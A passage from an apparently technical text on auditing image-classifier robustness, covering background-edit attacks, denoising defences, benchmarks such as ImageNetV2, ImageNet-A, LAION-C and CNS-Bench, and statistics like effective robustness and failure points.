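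An attack tends to keep edits whose flaws help fool the classifier, so a random-edit control can't rule those flaws out. The evaluator can render the chosen edit again from new random noise, and then with a different generator. If the errors persist, a flaw specific to one image or one generator is unlikely to be the cause. Generators may still share flaws, as several did in the paintings from Asperti's experiment, so errors that persist with a second generator don't rule out a shared flaw.

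The evaluator can collect real photographs of huskies on snow and on grass, matched for pose, size and lighting. If the classifier makes more errors on the snowy ones, an image generator cannot be the cause. Such photographs are scarce for unusual scenes, and they may differ in ways that nobody matched, such as the camera. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with randomly replaced backgrounds, and its accuracy on real ImageNet validation photographs rose from 77.48% to 79.00%. This suggests indirectly that the weakness ImageNet-E exposed also matters for real photographs, although the extra variety in training could have helped for another reason.

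### Defences that shift their own inputs

Some defences try to remove an attacker's perturbation by adding noise to a picture and then denoising it before it reaches the classifier. The unedited control images in ImageNet-E go through the same process, though the defences usually add much more noise. These defences can therefore cause errors themselves.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, studied a defence that makes many noisy copies of a picture, cleans each with a diffusion model, and takes the classifier's most common answer. The method comes with a guarantee: no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the answer, where

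R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of copies that get the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.64.

The diffusion model cleans a copy by estimating the noise and subtracting it. If the true noise is σε and the estimate is σε̂, the cleaned picture is

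x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

Any mistake in the estimate stays in the picture, multiplied by σ. If such mistakes move a tenth of the copies from the most common answer to the second, the shares become 80% and 20%, and R falls to about 0.42. This shrinks the guarantee by a third, even though the final answer is the same and nobody has attacked the picture.

On 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the distance between the original and the cleaned picture grew with σ, both in pixel values and in LPIPS, and they call this covariate shift. Distance alone doesn't show a shift, because a cleaned picture of a dog with different but realistic whiskers would also differ from the original. Their training results are more informative. They kept the diffusion model fixed and compared three ways of preparing the classifier. The table gives the share of pictures classified correctly with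 a guarantee up to the stated radius, with accuracy on unattacked pictures in brackets.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary pictures | 45.2% (78.4%) | 40% (73%) |
| Further trained on randomly noised and cleaned pictures | 57.0% (79.0%) | 49% (76%) |
| Further trained on noise chosen to cause errors after cleaning | 62.8% (75.2%) | 56% (79%) |

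Training on cleaned pictures raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures by 11.8 points, while accuracy on unattacked pictures hardly changed. Much of the weakness therefore came from a mismatch between the cleaning program and the classifier. Some of the gain could still come from the extra training itself. Training a classifier for equally long on untouched pictures would test this. The ImageNet figures are based on only 100 pictures, so a 7-point gap there is a difference of seven pictures.

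An evaluator can separate errors caused by the defence from errors caused by the attack by testing attacked and unattacked pictures, each with and without the defence. Suppose accuracy on unattacked pictures is 95% without the defence and 85% with it, and accuracy on attacked pictures with the defence is 70%. The defence alone lowers accuracy by 10 points, and the attack lowers it by another 15. Comparing only 95% with 70% would wrongly attribute all 25 points to the attack. Training the classifier on pictures cleaned by the defence may recover some of the 10 points, whereas a stronger cleaning step could increase that loss.

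### An audit of 1,000 attacked images

The numbers in this audit are illustrative. An evaluator starts with 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs that a classifier labels correctly. The attack tries many written descriptions of a new background, uses an editing program to draw each one behind the object, and keeps the description that most degrades the classifier's performance. The classifier mislabels 400 of the 1,000 attacked images, so the attack's raw success rate is 40%.

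For each photograph, the evaluator also makes a reconstruction and a version edited with a randomly chosen description. A second editing program makes its own versions from the random description and the attack's description. People check the labels on every version, and in 100 of the 1,000 sets they reject the original label for at least one version. The classifier misclassified the attacked image in 70 of those sets. Removing all 100 sets leaves 900 photographs and 330 errors, so the attack's corrected success rate is 36.7%.

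| Version of the 900 photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, first program | 18 | 2.0% |
| Random background, first program | 108 | 12.0% |
| Attack's background, first program | 330 | 36.7% |
| Random background, second program | 99 | 11.0% |
| Attack's background, second program | 216 | 24.0% |

With the first program, the attack's backgrounds caused 24.7 points more errors than random ones. To find the uncertainty, the evaluator counts the photographs on which the two versions disagree. The classifier was wrong only on the attack's version for b = 250 photographs and only on the random version for c = 28. With n = 900, the difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

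√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(278 − 54.8) / 900 ≈ 1.66 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 21.4 to 27.9 points. With the second program, 150 photographs were misclassified only with the attack's background and 33 only with the random one, a difference of 13.0 points with an interval from 10.2 to 15.8.

The evaluator can then report that the attack caused errors on 36.7% of images that kept their label, and that its choice of backgrounds raised the error rate by 24.7 points (21.4 to 27.9) over random backgrounds from the same program. The evaluator can also report that the same choices added 13.0 points (10.2 to 15.8) when another program drew them. These results apply to photographs like the ones tested, which the classifier originally got right. The smaller effect with the second program suggests that the attack partly exploited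 how the first program draws, although the second may also have followed the descriptions less closely.

The 24.7-point difference measures the effect of the attack's choice of background, so the evaluator should not report it as the effect of changing the background. The random versions also have new backgrounds, and some of their 108 errors may come from the same reliance on background. Subtracting those errors does not explain why random backgrounds cause them.

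Suppose the evaluator repeats the audit on another classifier. The reconstructions again cause 18 errors and the attack's backgrounds 330, but random backgrounds from the first program cause 306. The classifier is wrong only on the attack's version for 120 photographs and only on the random version for 96. The error rates differ by 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 5.9, so searching for bad backgrounds may have caused no more errors than choosing them at random.

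Replacing the background at random raised the error rate from 2% to 34%. The classifier may depend on familiar backgrounds, or the editing program may damage the picture whenever it draws a new background. Either could explain the increase, and editing more photographs with the same program wouldn't show which explanation is right.

The evaluator therefore finds 60 real photographs of suitable objects in unusual places and 60 of the same classes in their usual surroundings. The classifier gets 12 of the first group wrong and 7 of the second. The difference is 8.3 points, but the interval runs from about −5 to 21, so the unusual places may have no effect or may account for a large part of the 32-point rise. The evaluator can report the rise but cannot identify its cause. Narrowing the interval to about 4 points on either side would take roughly 630 photographs in each group.

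## Benchmarks made from photographs and corrupted images

Collecting hundreds of matched photographs takes a long time, so evaluators often use a ready-made benchmark. The best-known ones hold thousands of images, and researchers have published scores on them for hundreds of classifiers. Few include matched controls, so to interpret a low score, an evaluator has to know where the images came from and what else changed along with the property under test.

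### Photographs collected anew

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make a test set with no distribution shift, called ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced the ImageNet validation set. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right class. This gave them 10,000 new photographs, ten per class. Classifiers still did worse on these than on the original validation set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. ResNet-152's accuracy, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%.

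The drop is too large to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for 10,000 images is only about one point either way. The results also count against years of tuning on the same validation photographs as the cause. Tuning should have made newer classifiers lose more than older ones, but the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs are slightly harder.

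The difficulty of ImageNetV2 depends on the workers' votes. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as showing its class. *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022) describes the three versions of ImageNetV2: one matches the selection frequencies of the original photographs, one requires a frequency of at least 0.7, and one takes the ten photographs with the highest frequencies in each class. With only the easiest photographs, Recht and colleagues recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. A cleaning rule that few papers would mention can therefore change accuracy by ten points.

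Even the matched version may be harder than intended. A photograph that 60% of all workers would pick can get eight votes out of ten by luck, and matching on votes then pairs it with a clearer photograph. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the drop in accuracy to this effect and estimates that less than 3.6 points remain. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that people do about equally well on both sets.

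*ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, uses photographs of objects with deliberately randomized backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so a classifier can't rely on a teapot being upright on a kitchen table. Performance was 40–45% lower than on other benchmarks.

Random settings stop a classifier from using the background as a clue, but because all three change at once, they don't show which one caused an error. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 ObjectNet images in the 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet, and notes that they also vary more in contrast, scale and occlusion and often show several objects. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the original test for giving classifiers whole cluttered scenes rather than just the labelled object. An answer scored as wrong may therefore name another object in the picture, as with the dog on the sofa.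 Taori and colleagues report that a substantial drop remains after allowing for such problems. This remaining drop is a better estimate of the classifier's weakness than the original 40–45%.

ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) points out that some of the more abstract renditions lack natural textures that classifiers rely on. A cartoon husky has no fur texture, and it may also have enormous eyes and no lawn behind it. Any of these differences could cause an error, so a low score on ImageNet-R doesn't by itself show that a classifier depends on texture.

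### Corruptions and the RobustBench rankings

ImageNet-C applies corruptions to ImageNet validation photographs by formula. *RobustART* (2021) lists 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), each at five levels of severity. Every corrupted picture has an original with the same object, pose and scene, which an evaluator can use as a control. The label can still be in doubt, because heavy blur may remove the details that separate a husky from a malamute even if the animal is still recognisable as a dog.

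RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers under AutoAttack, has separate rankings for pixel-limited attacks and common corruptions. Every classifier in the corruption rankings gets the same pictures and is scored on its average result, whereas in the attack rankings AutoAttack searches for the most damaging perturbation of each picture for each classifier. A classifier can therefore do well in one ranking and badly in the other.

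| Benchmark | Source of the images | What stays fixed | What varies | What a low score can mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New Flickr photographs, selected by ImageNet's procedure | Website, period, classes, labelling instructions | How clearly each picture shows its class | Weakness on slightly harder photographs, or a selection that made the set harder than intended |
| ObjectNet | New photographs with randomised settings | Object classes | Background, rotation and viewpoint, along with scale, occlusion and clutter | Reliance on usual poses or surroundings, or trouble finding the labelled object |
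| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | Object classes | Style and texture, often with proportions and background | Reliance on photographic texture, or no experience of the style |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation photographs, damaged by formula | Object, pose and scene | Type and severity of the damage | Sensitivity to the damage, or loss of the detail that the label depends on |
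| RobustBench, pixel-limited attacks | Test pictures altered separately for each classifier | Size limit and set of attacks | The perturbation | A worst-case weakness within the limit, or pictures whose label no longer fits |
| RobustBench, corruptions | Ready-made corrupted sets such as CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C | The pictures, for all classifiers | Type and severity of the damage | An average weakness to these corruptions, or few similar pictures in training |

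### ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because a model failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs that one kind of classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. They worked in four steps:

1. Download photographs tagged with one of 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.
2. Show ten crops of each to two versions of ResNet-50. Discard the photograph if either version gets any crop right or gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
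3. Keep at most 15 photographs for each kind of mistake, such as "lynx" for a Persian cat.
4. Choose by hand the ones that clearly show a single class.

The dragonfly class started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and 80 of those were picked by hand. The finished set has 7,500 photographs across all classes.

Unlike an ordinary attack, this procedure selects pictures without altering them. It is the "test set attack" that Gilmer and colleagues described, run on a huge pool of candidates. The pictures are natural, so no editing program could have caused the errors, but they also have no originals to serve as controls. After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several causes, such as classifiers associating hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds or snow with shovels. These are reasonable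 guesses. To test the one about feeders, an evaluator would need photographs of feeders with and without hummingbirds.

Although each photograph in ImageNet-A is real, the collection is a poor measure of how often classifiers fail. The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, and the finished set contains about one in a thousand photographs from the original pool. A classifier could therefore have 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A and still have high accuracy on dragonfly photographs in general.

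The selection also makes comparisons between classifiers unfair. Suppose classifiers A and B each get 20% of photographs wrong, and both are wrong on the same 10%. If someone keeps only the photographs that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern in real scores. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance (0.5% for 200 classes) on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

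Keeping only the images a classifier gets wrong also raises the share of wrong labels. If 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs had the wrong tag, nearly all of those 814 would pass the filter, because a correct prediction would not match the tag and would count as an error. They would make up about 9% of the 8,925 photographs that remained. ImageNet-A is protected from this by hand selection, for which graduate students memorised the classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy at roughly 90%.

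They also report an FID of about 50 between ImageNet-A and the ImageNet validation set, compared with about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets. This suggests a large shift, although the sets also differ in size and number of classes.

Networks that were not used for filtering also misclassify most of the photographs. A new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch got only 2.17% of them right, while ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Training against pixel attacks lowered the score to 1.68%, and pre-training on about ten times as much data raised it to 11.41%. Changing the network's design helped more. One 152-layer network reached 22.4%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, reached 28.2%.

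Models trained on images and captions from the web have since closed most of the gap. Google's CoCa reached 90.2% in 2022, about the same as the human estimate. However, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, a 2026 audit by Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, reported only 34.17% for versions of CLIP that had gone through extra training against pixel attacks. A high score shows that a model can classify photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. To find out where that model fails, an evaluator would have to use it to filter a new pool of photographs.

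### Effective robustness

A classifier that improves on ordinary photographs usually improves on shifted ones too. A higher score under shift may therefore reflect better classification in general and no special resistance to the shift. Taori and colleagues separate the two with a measure they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the shifted set expected of a classifier with that standard accuracy. The estimate of β comes from a straight line fitted to the accuracies of 78 classifiers trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. Before the fit, each accuracy p is converted to ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

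The simpler linear fit from the ImageNetV2 study is accurate enough for an example. It predicts that accuracy on the new test set is 1.11 × the original accuracy − 20.2, in percentage points.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75% | 85% |
| Expected accuracy on ImageNetV2 | 63.1% | 74.2% |
| Measured accuracy on ImageNetV2 | 66% | 74% |
| Effective robustness | +2.9 points | −0.2 points |

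B is the better classifier on both sets, but it does no better on the new photographs than its ordinary accuracy predicts. A does.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers and found that most methods meant to improve robustness gave little or none on the newly collected photographs in ImageNetV2. Even one of the best results was a small gain. A network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. More data wasn't enough on its own, since another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

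A method can make a classifier worse and still score well on effective robustness. On sets of nearly identical video frames, networks trained against pixel attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than ordinary ResNet-50s. They had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the line predicted an even lower score on those frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a method changes the same network's accuracy on the shifted data. For one attack-trained network on ImageNet-R, effective robustness was 22.7 points and relative robustness was 5.7. If the original network lay on the line, the other 17 points came only from the drop in ordinary accuracy, which lowered the line's prediction.

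They also checked whether robustness on the artificial tests predicts robustness on the natural ones. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to pixel attacks. A high RobustBench rank for either corruptions or pixel attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness on new photographs. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did. However, training on those corruptions didn't produce much effective robustness.

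Effective robustness is harder to interpret for models trained on web data, because β comes from classifiers trained only on ImageNet. Suppose ImageNet-trained classifiers with 75% accuracy on photographs get 25% of sketches right, while a web-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs gets 70% of sketches right. The web-trained model's effective robustness is 45 points, but it may have learned what objects look like in any style or may have seen many sketches in training.

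Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested these explanations with CLIP. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), they removed the training images that most resembled the test images and trained again. Accuracy fell on some benchmarks but stayed high overall. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they sorted the training images by style so that they could train a model on photographs without any renditions. They found that images in the same style as the test set accounted for much of CLIP's performance. The two results are compatible because removing near-copies of the test sketches still leaves plenty of other sketches to learn from. A large effective robustness on ImageNet-R is therefore good evidence that a web-trained model can handle renditions, but not that it could handle a style it has never seen.

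### LAION-C: distortions that the web doesn't contain

Corruptions raise the same problem as styles. The images in ImageNet-C were unfamiliar to classifiers trained on clean ImageNet photographs. But LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web that is used to train models, contains plenty of noisy, blurred, foggy and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found examples from all four ImageNet-C groups just by searching for the names of the corruptions and related words.

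One benchmark uses six distortions designed to be very rare online. It groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, and uses 273 validation photographs for each broad class. Applying each distortion at five strengths produces 131,040 pictures. The strengths were set so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing at the highest strength.

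The table gives accuracy averaged over all five strengths. Random guessing would score 6.25%. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest overall score.

| Distortion | How it changes the photograph | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 28.0% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture with short, bent vertical strokes | 18.8% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
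| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colour channels | 20.8% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 by 14 grid | 23.4% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 7.0% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
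| Average | | 19.9% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both long superseded, averaged 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the pictures. Li and colleagues call the results a turning point because people used to do much better than models on distorted pictures, and the best models now do as well as people or better.

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is: the search for similar pictures, an FID of about 70 compared with about 40, and lower classifier scores. The scores are the weakest evidence, because a picture can be hard to classify for reasons other than being unfamiliar. For example, completely black squares are common online but impossible to classify. Interpreting the FIDs also requires a baseline, the FID between LAION and the undistorted photographs.

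The human comparison was careful but small. Nineteen students each classified 600 pictures in a darkened room. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student worked with only two of the distortions, so about six students saw each distortion. The 55.2% for the "best person" is the average of the best scores on each distortion, which may come from different people.

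A model that beats people here isn't necessarily better at recognising objects. The stickers hid about 66% of the object at the lowest strength and about 92% at the highest. Li and colleagues suspect that some models use the background still visible between the stickers, where a patch of water may be enough to guess "boat". A picture that people can't identify would fail the label check described earlier, so the strongest distortions test how well a model guesses from small visible clues as well as how well it recognises an object.

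The pattern of errors also suggests that models and people work differently. Li and colleagues measured error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A model and a person agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If the model gets 70% of pictures right and the person gets 50%, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 50% by chance. If they agree on 65%, κ is (0.65 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3. In the experiment, κ between models and people was at most about 0.45, where 1 would mean that they made errors on exactly the same pictures.

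LAION-C ranks models somewhat differently from ImageNet-C. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that they put about 17% of model pairs in opposite orders.

### A shift depends on the training data

To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information for classification, Li and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on two billion LAION images and fine-tuned it on other ImageNet photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, and stayed above 99% on undistorted photographs.

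The same test pictures lay outside the original model's training data but not the retrained model's. Calling ImageNet-C "out of distribution" is therefore incomplete without naming the model, because whether the corruptions are new depends on what that model was trained on. The distance between ImageNet-C and clean ImageNet photographs, however, is the same whichever model is tested.

An evaluator should report both the reference distribution and what is known about the training data. If the training data is public, a search like the one for LAION-C can show whether it contains similar images. The makers of commercial models rarely publish their data, so outsiders can test how well a model classifies foggy images but usually can't tell whether it was trained on any. New distortions are useful only until models are trained on them. LAION-C has been public since 2025, and later models may have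 been trained on its images or imitations of them, although Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it.

### Two audits of vision-language models

Many current models answer questions about pictures instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models with 49 kinds of alteration. Forty-two of these have three strengths and seven are either on or off, which gives 133 settings. The alterations include the noise, blur, weather and digital damage of ImageNet-C, changes to geometry, colour and resolution, covered areas, and a "VLM-specific" group of text overlays, watermarks and borders.

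The main results come from nine of the models on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. How bad an alteration looked was a poor guide to how much damage it did:

- The strongest upsampling, a change of resolution, lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model.
- Turning the picture upside down cost 10.3 points on average, inverting its colours 10.1, and mirroring it 6.9.
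- The mildest glass blur cost 8.1 points, more than the stronger versions did.
- The strongest JPEG compression cost less than one point in the two model families with detailed results.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models handle meaning well but are fragile when the spatial structure of a picture changes. The upsampling results support this well. The flip results support it less clearly, because the benchmark keeps the original question and answer after altering the picture. If the question is which of two people stands on the left, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer. Inverting the colours likewise changes the answer to a question about the colour of a car. In these cases the alteration changes the label, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Questions about image style had the largest average drop of any category, 5.3 points, and some alterations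 may change the style itself. Checking the labels of the flipped and inverted pictures would show how much of the 10-point drops remains after accounting for changed answers.

The groups also mix unlike changes. "Resolution" includes both upsampling and solarising, which reverses the bright tones. "VLM-specific" includes borders, which only surround the scene, and added text, which can suggest a wrong answer. An average for either group would therefore be hard to interpret.

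A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading. Saxena and colleagues tested models with and without pictures and found that pictures raised accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions. One model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with pictures and about 24% without. Its accuracy can't fall much when the pictures get worse, because it gained little from them. Dividing each drop by the gain from having pictures corrects for this. Turning pictures upside down removed about 22% of that gain on MMBench.

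The audit by Jia and colleagues covers 22 models and puts three kinds of test under the heading of natural adversarial scenarios:

| Test | Source of the images | Reported accuracy | What else could explain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typographic changes | Photographs of objects with misleading words attached, and ImageNet pictures with words added digitally | 31.6% for attack-trained CLIP on the photographs | The words are a second thing in the picture that the model could name |
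| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 34.17% for attack-trained CLIP | Selection against one kind of classifier |
| Language-induced examples | Generated pictures of ten animals, from descriptions chosen to cause errors | 38.25% for CLIP | Flaws from the generator, or pictures that don't show the animal |

SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, did best in nearly all of the tests. Jia and colleagues also report that CLIP models trained against pixel attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A and on the photographs with misleading words. This fits the earlier finding that such training lowered ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A. Jia and colleagues say the two kinds of CLIP are comparable on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but also that the attack-trained versions often lose accuracy on standard benchmarks. Measuring effective robustness would show whether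 the drop on ImageNet-A goes beyond that loss.

The images called "natural" in these three tests differ widely. Only ImageNet-A consists entirely of unaltered, unstaged photographs. The typographic photographs show real objects to which somebody attached a label. For the third test, a search program tried descriptions such as two green dogs in clothes on a foggy day, and kept those whose generated pictures a classifier mislabelled. The program also favoured pictures that CLIP scored as close to the requested animal, but that score can't replace human judgement of what a picture shows.

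The accuracies also aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks have different numbers of classes. Random guessing gets 10% with ten animals, 1% with the 100 categories of the typographic photographs, and 0.5% with the 200 classes of ImageNet-A. CLIP's 38.25% on ten animals is therefore worse than it looks next to the other two accuracies.

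## Benchmarks made with image generators

An image generator can show the same husky under light, moderate and heavy snow with everything else unchanged, by starting every picture from the same random noise and adding a little more snow each time. No benchmark of photographs contains such a series. The snow is the nuisance factor, a property that should not affect the label, and the picture without snow is the control image for the others.

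Generated images differ from photographs even without an added content change such as snow, and some don't show the intended class. Both problems also affect LANCE and ImageNet-E, which edit existing photographs.

### Generated pictures before any edit

Newer generators still have the first fault. In *GenSyn10* (2026), Khan, Anwar and Hassan used three generators from late 2025 to make 60,000 pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and shrank them to CIFAR-10's resolution. The FID between these pictures and the CIFAR-10 training photographs was 35.17. All 17 classifiers they tested were 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points less accurate on the generated pictures than on photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 84.7%.

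Part of that drop may come from the prompts, because a fifth of them specified harder pictures, with partly hidden objects or slight motion blur. But after training on the generated pictures, ResNet-50 got 98.7% of them right, while its accuracy on photographs fell to 52.0%. The initial drop varied so much between classifiers that an evaluator has to rerun the unedited control for each one, as with ImageNet-E.

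*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that a neural network easily separates photographs from the output of four current generators. For classifiers trained normally on generated pictures, error on new generated pictures still roughly predicted error on photographs. The researchers also trained a classifier on correctly labeled generated pictures and incorrectly labeled photographs. It did badly on photographs, which no test using only generated pictures would have revealed. This kind of training wouldn't happen by accident, but the experiment shows that a good score on generated pictures doesn't guarantee a good score on photographs.

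### CNS-Bench: adding a nuisance factor by degrees

*CNS-Bench* (2025), by Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 nuisance factors. Eight factors are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are kinds of weather or airborne dirt, such as snow, fog and sandstorm. Each factor has six strengths, from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5.

Dünkel and colleagues first brought the images made by their generator, Stable Diffusion, closer to ImageNet. The generator converts each word of a prompt into a text embedding, a vector that guides the image. A class name can guide it poorly, as with "crane", which names two ImageNet classes, a bird and a machine. They left the generator unchanged and adjusted the embedding for each class to make the generator as good as possible at removing noise from ImageNet photographs of that class.

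On 100 randomly chosen classes, this lowered the FID from ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.68 to 0.74. The pictures probably became more like ImageNet photographs, though the remaining FID shows that the two sets still differ. Some of the gain in accuracy could also come from fewer pictures of the wrong object.

The second step adds the nuisance factor through an adapter, a small set of extra weights θ_A that changes the generator's own weights θ:

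θ* = θ + s · θ_A

Each pair of class and factor has its own adapter, 1,400 in all, and the number s sets the adapter's strength. Each adapter is trained by comparing how the generator responds to a class name alone and to the same name with a phrase such as "in heavy snow" added. The early steps of generation fix a picture's layout, so the adapter is switched on only for the last 75% of the steps. As a result, the snow changes the surface of the scene more than its structure.

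The strength s doesn't measure how much snow a person sees. In a user study, participants could clearly identify the nuisance factor in only 24% of pictures at strength 1, compared with 84% at strength 2.5. Most classifiers lost about one point of accuracy at strength 1, but this is weak evidence that they can cope with light snow, because most of those pictures didn't clearly show any.

With a series of strengths, an evaluator can find a classifier's failure point for each picture, the lowest strength at which it gives a wrong answer:

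failure point = min{s : f(x_s) ≠ c}

Here x_s is the picture at strength s, f is the classifier and c is the intended class. If a classifier correctly labels a picture "husky" at strengths 0, 0.5 and 1 but labels it "wolf" at 1.5, its failure point for that picture is 1.5, even if it is correct again at 2. Counting the failure points at each strength over many pictures shows how failures build up. They built up gradually under snow, but under the cartoon style many came at once at a strength of about 1.5.

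Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have started to predict "comic book", another ImageNet class. If so, part of the sudden failure is a labelling problem, because a comic-style drawing of a husky may fit both "husky" and "comic book", just as the photograph of a dog on a sofa may fit two labels.

The adapters can also change more than the named factor, because they learn from whatever the generator associates with huskies in snow, which might include a certain pose or kind of landscape. Dünkel and colleagues accept that they can't always attribute a failure to the factor they meant to change.

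### Filtering out-of-class images

An adapter that adds snow to a picture can, at high strength, destroy the object the picture is meant to show. To measure how often this kind of damage happens, the researchers assembled 2,966 series of pictures with increasing snow or cartoon style, each starting from a picture that showed its class. They assumed that pictures that were easy for classifiers still showed the class, and had graduate students label the rest. The share that clearly showed the class was 98% at strength 1, 84% at strength 2 and 71% at strength 2.5. Unless the pictures that no longer show their class are filtered out, even a perfect classifier's measured accuracy would fall as the strength increased.

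Their filter computes four similarity scores for each picture:

- between the picture and a caption naming the class, according to CLIP;
- between the picture and a caption naming the class and the nuisance factor, according to CLIP;
- between the picture and its version at strength 0, according to CLIP;
- the same comparison of the two pictures, according to DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions.

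The filter discards a picture if at least two scores are too low. On the labelled pictures, it removed 88% of the out-of-class images and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. An older kind of filter, which uses only CLIP's score for how well a picture matches its caption, removed 90% of the out-of-class images but wrongly discarded 36% of the good ones.

The filter tends to remove valid errors, because a picture that is hard for CLIP to match to "husky" is often hard for other classifiers too. Wrongly discarding pictures wouldn't matter if it happened at random. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 good pictures and 100 out-of-class ones, a classifier gets 700 of the good ones right, and half of the good pictures each filter discards are ones the classifier gets wrong.

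| Filter | Good pictures kept | Out-of-class images kept | Correct answers | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 70.0% |
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 700 | 63.6% |
| CLIP caption match only | 640 | 10 | 520 | 80.0% |
| Four scores | 880 | 12 | 640 | 71.7% |

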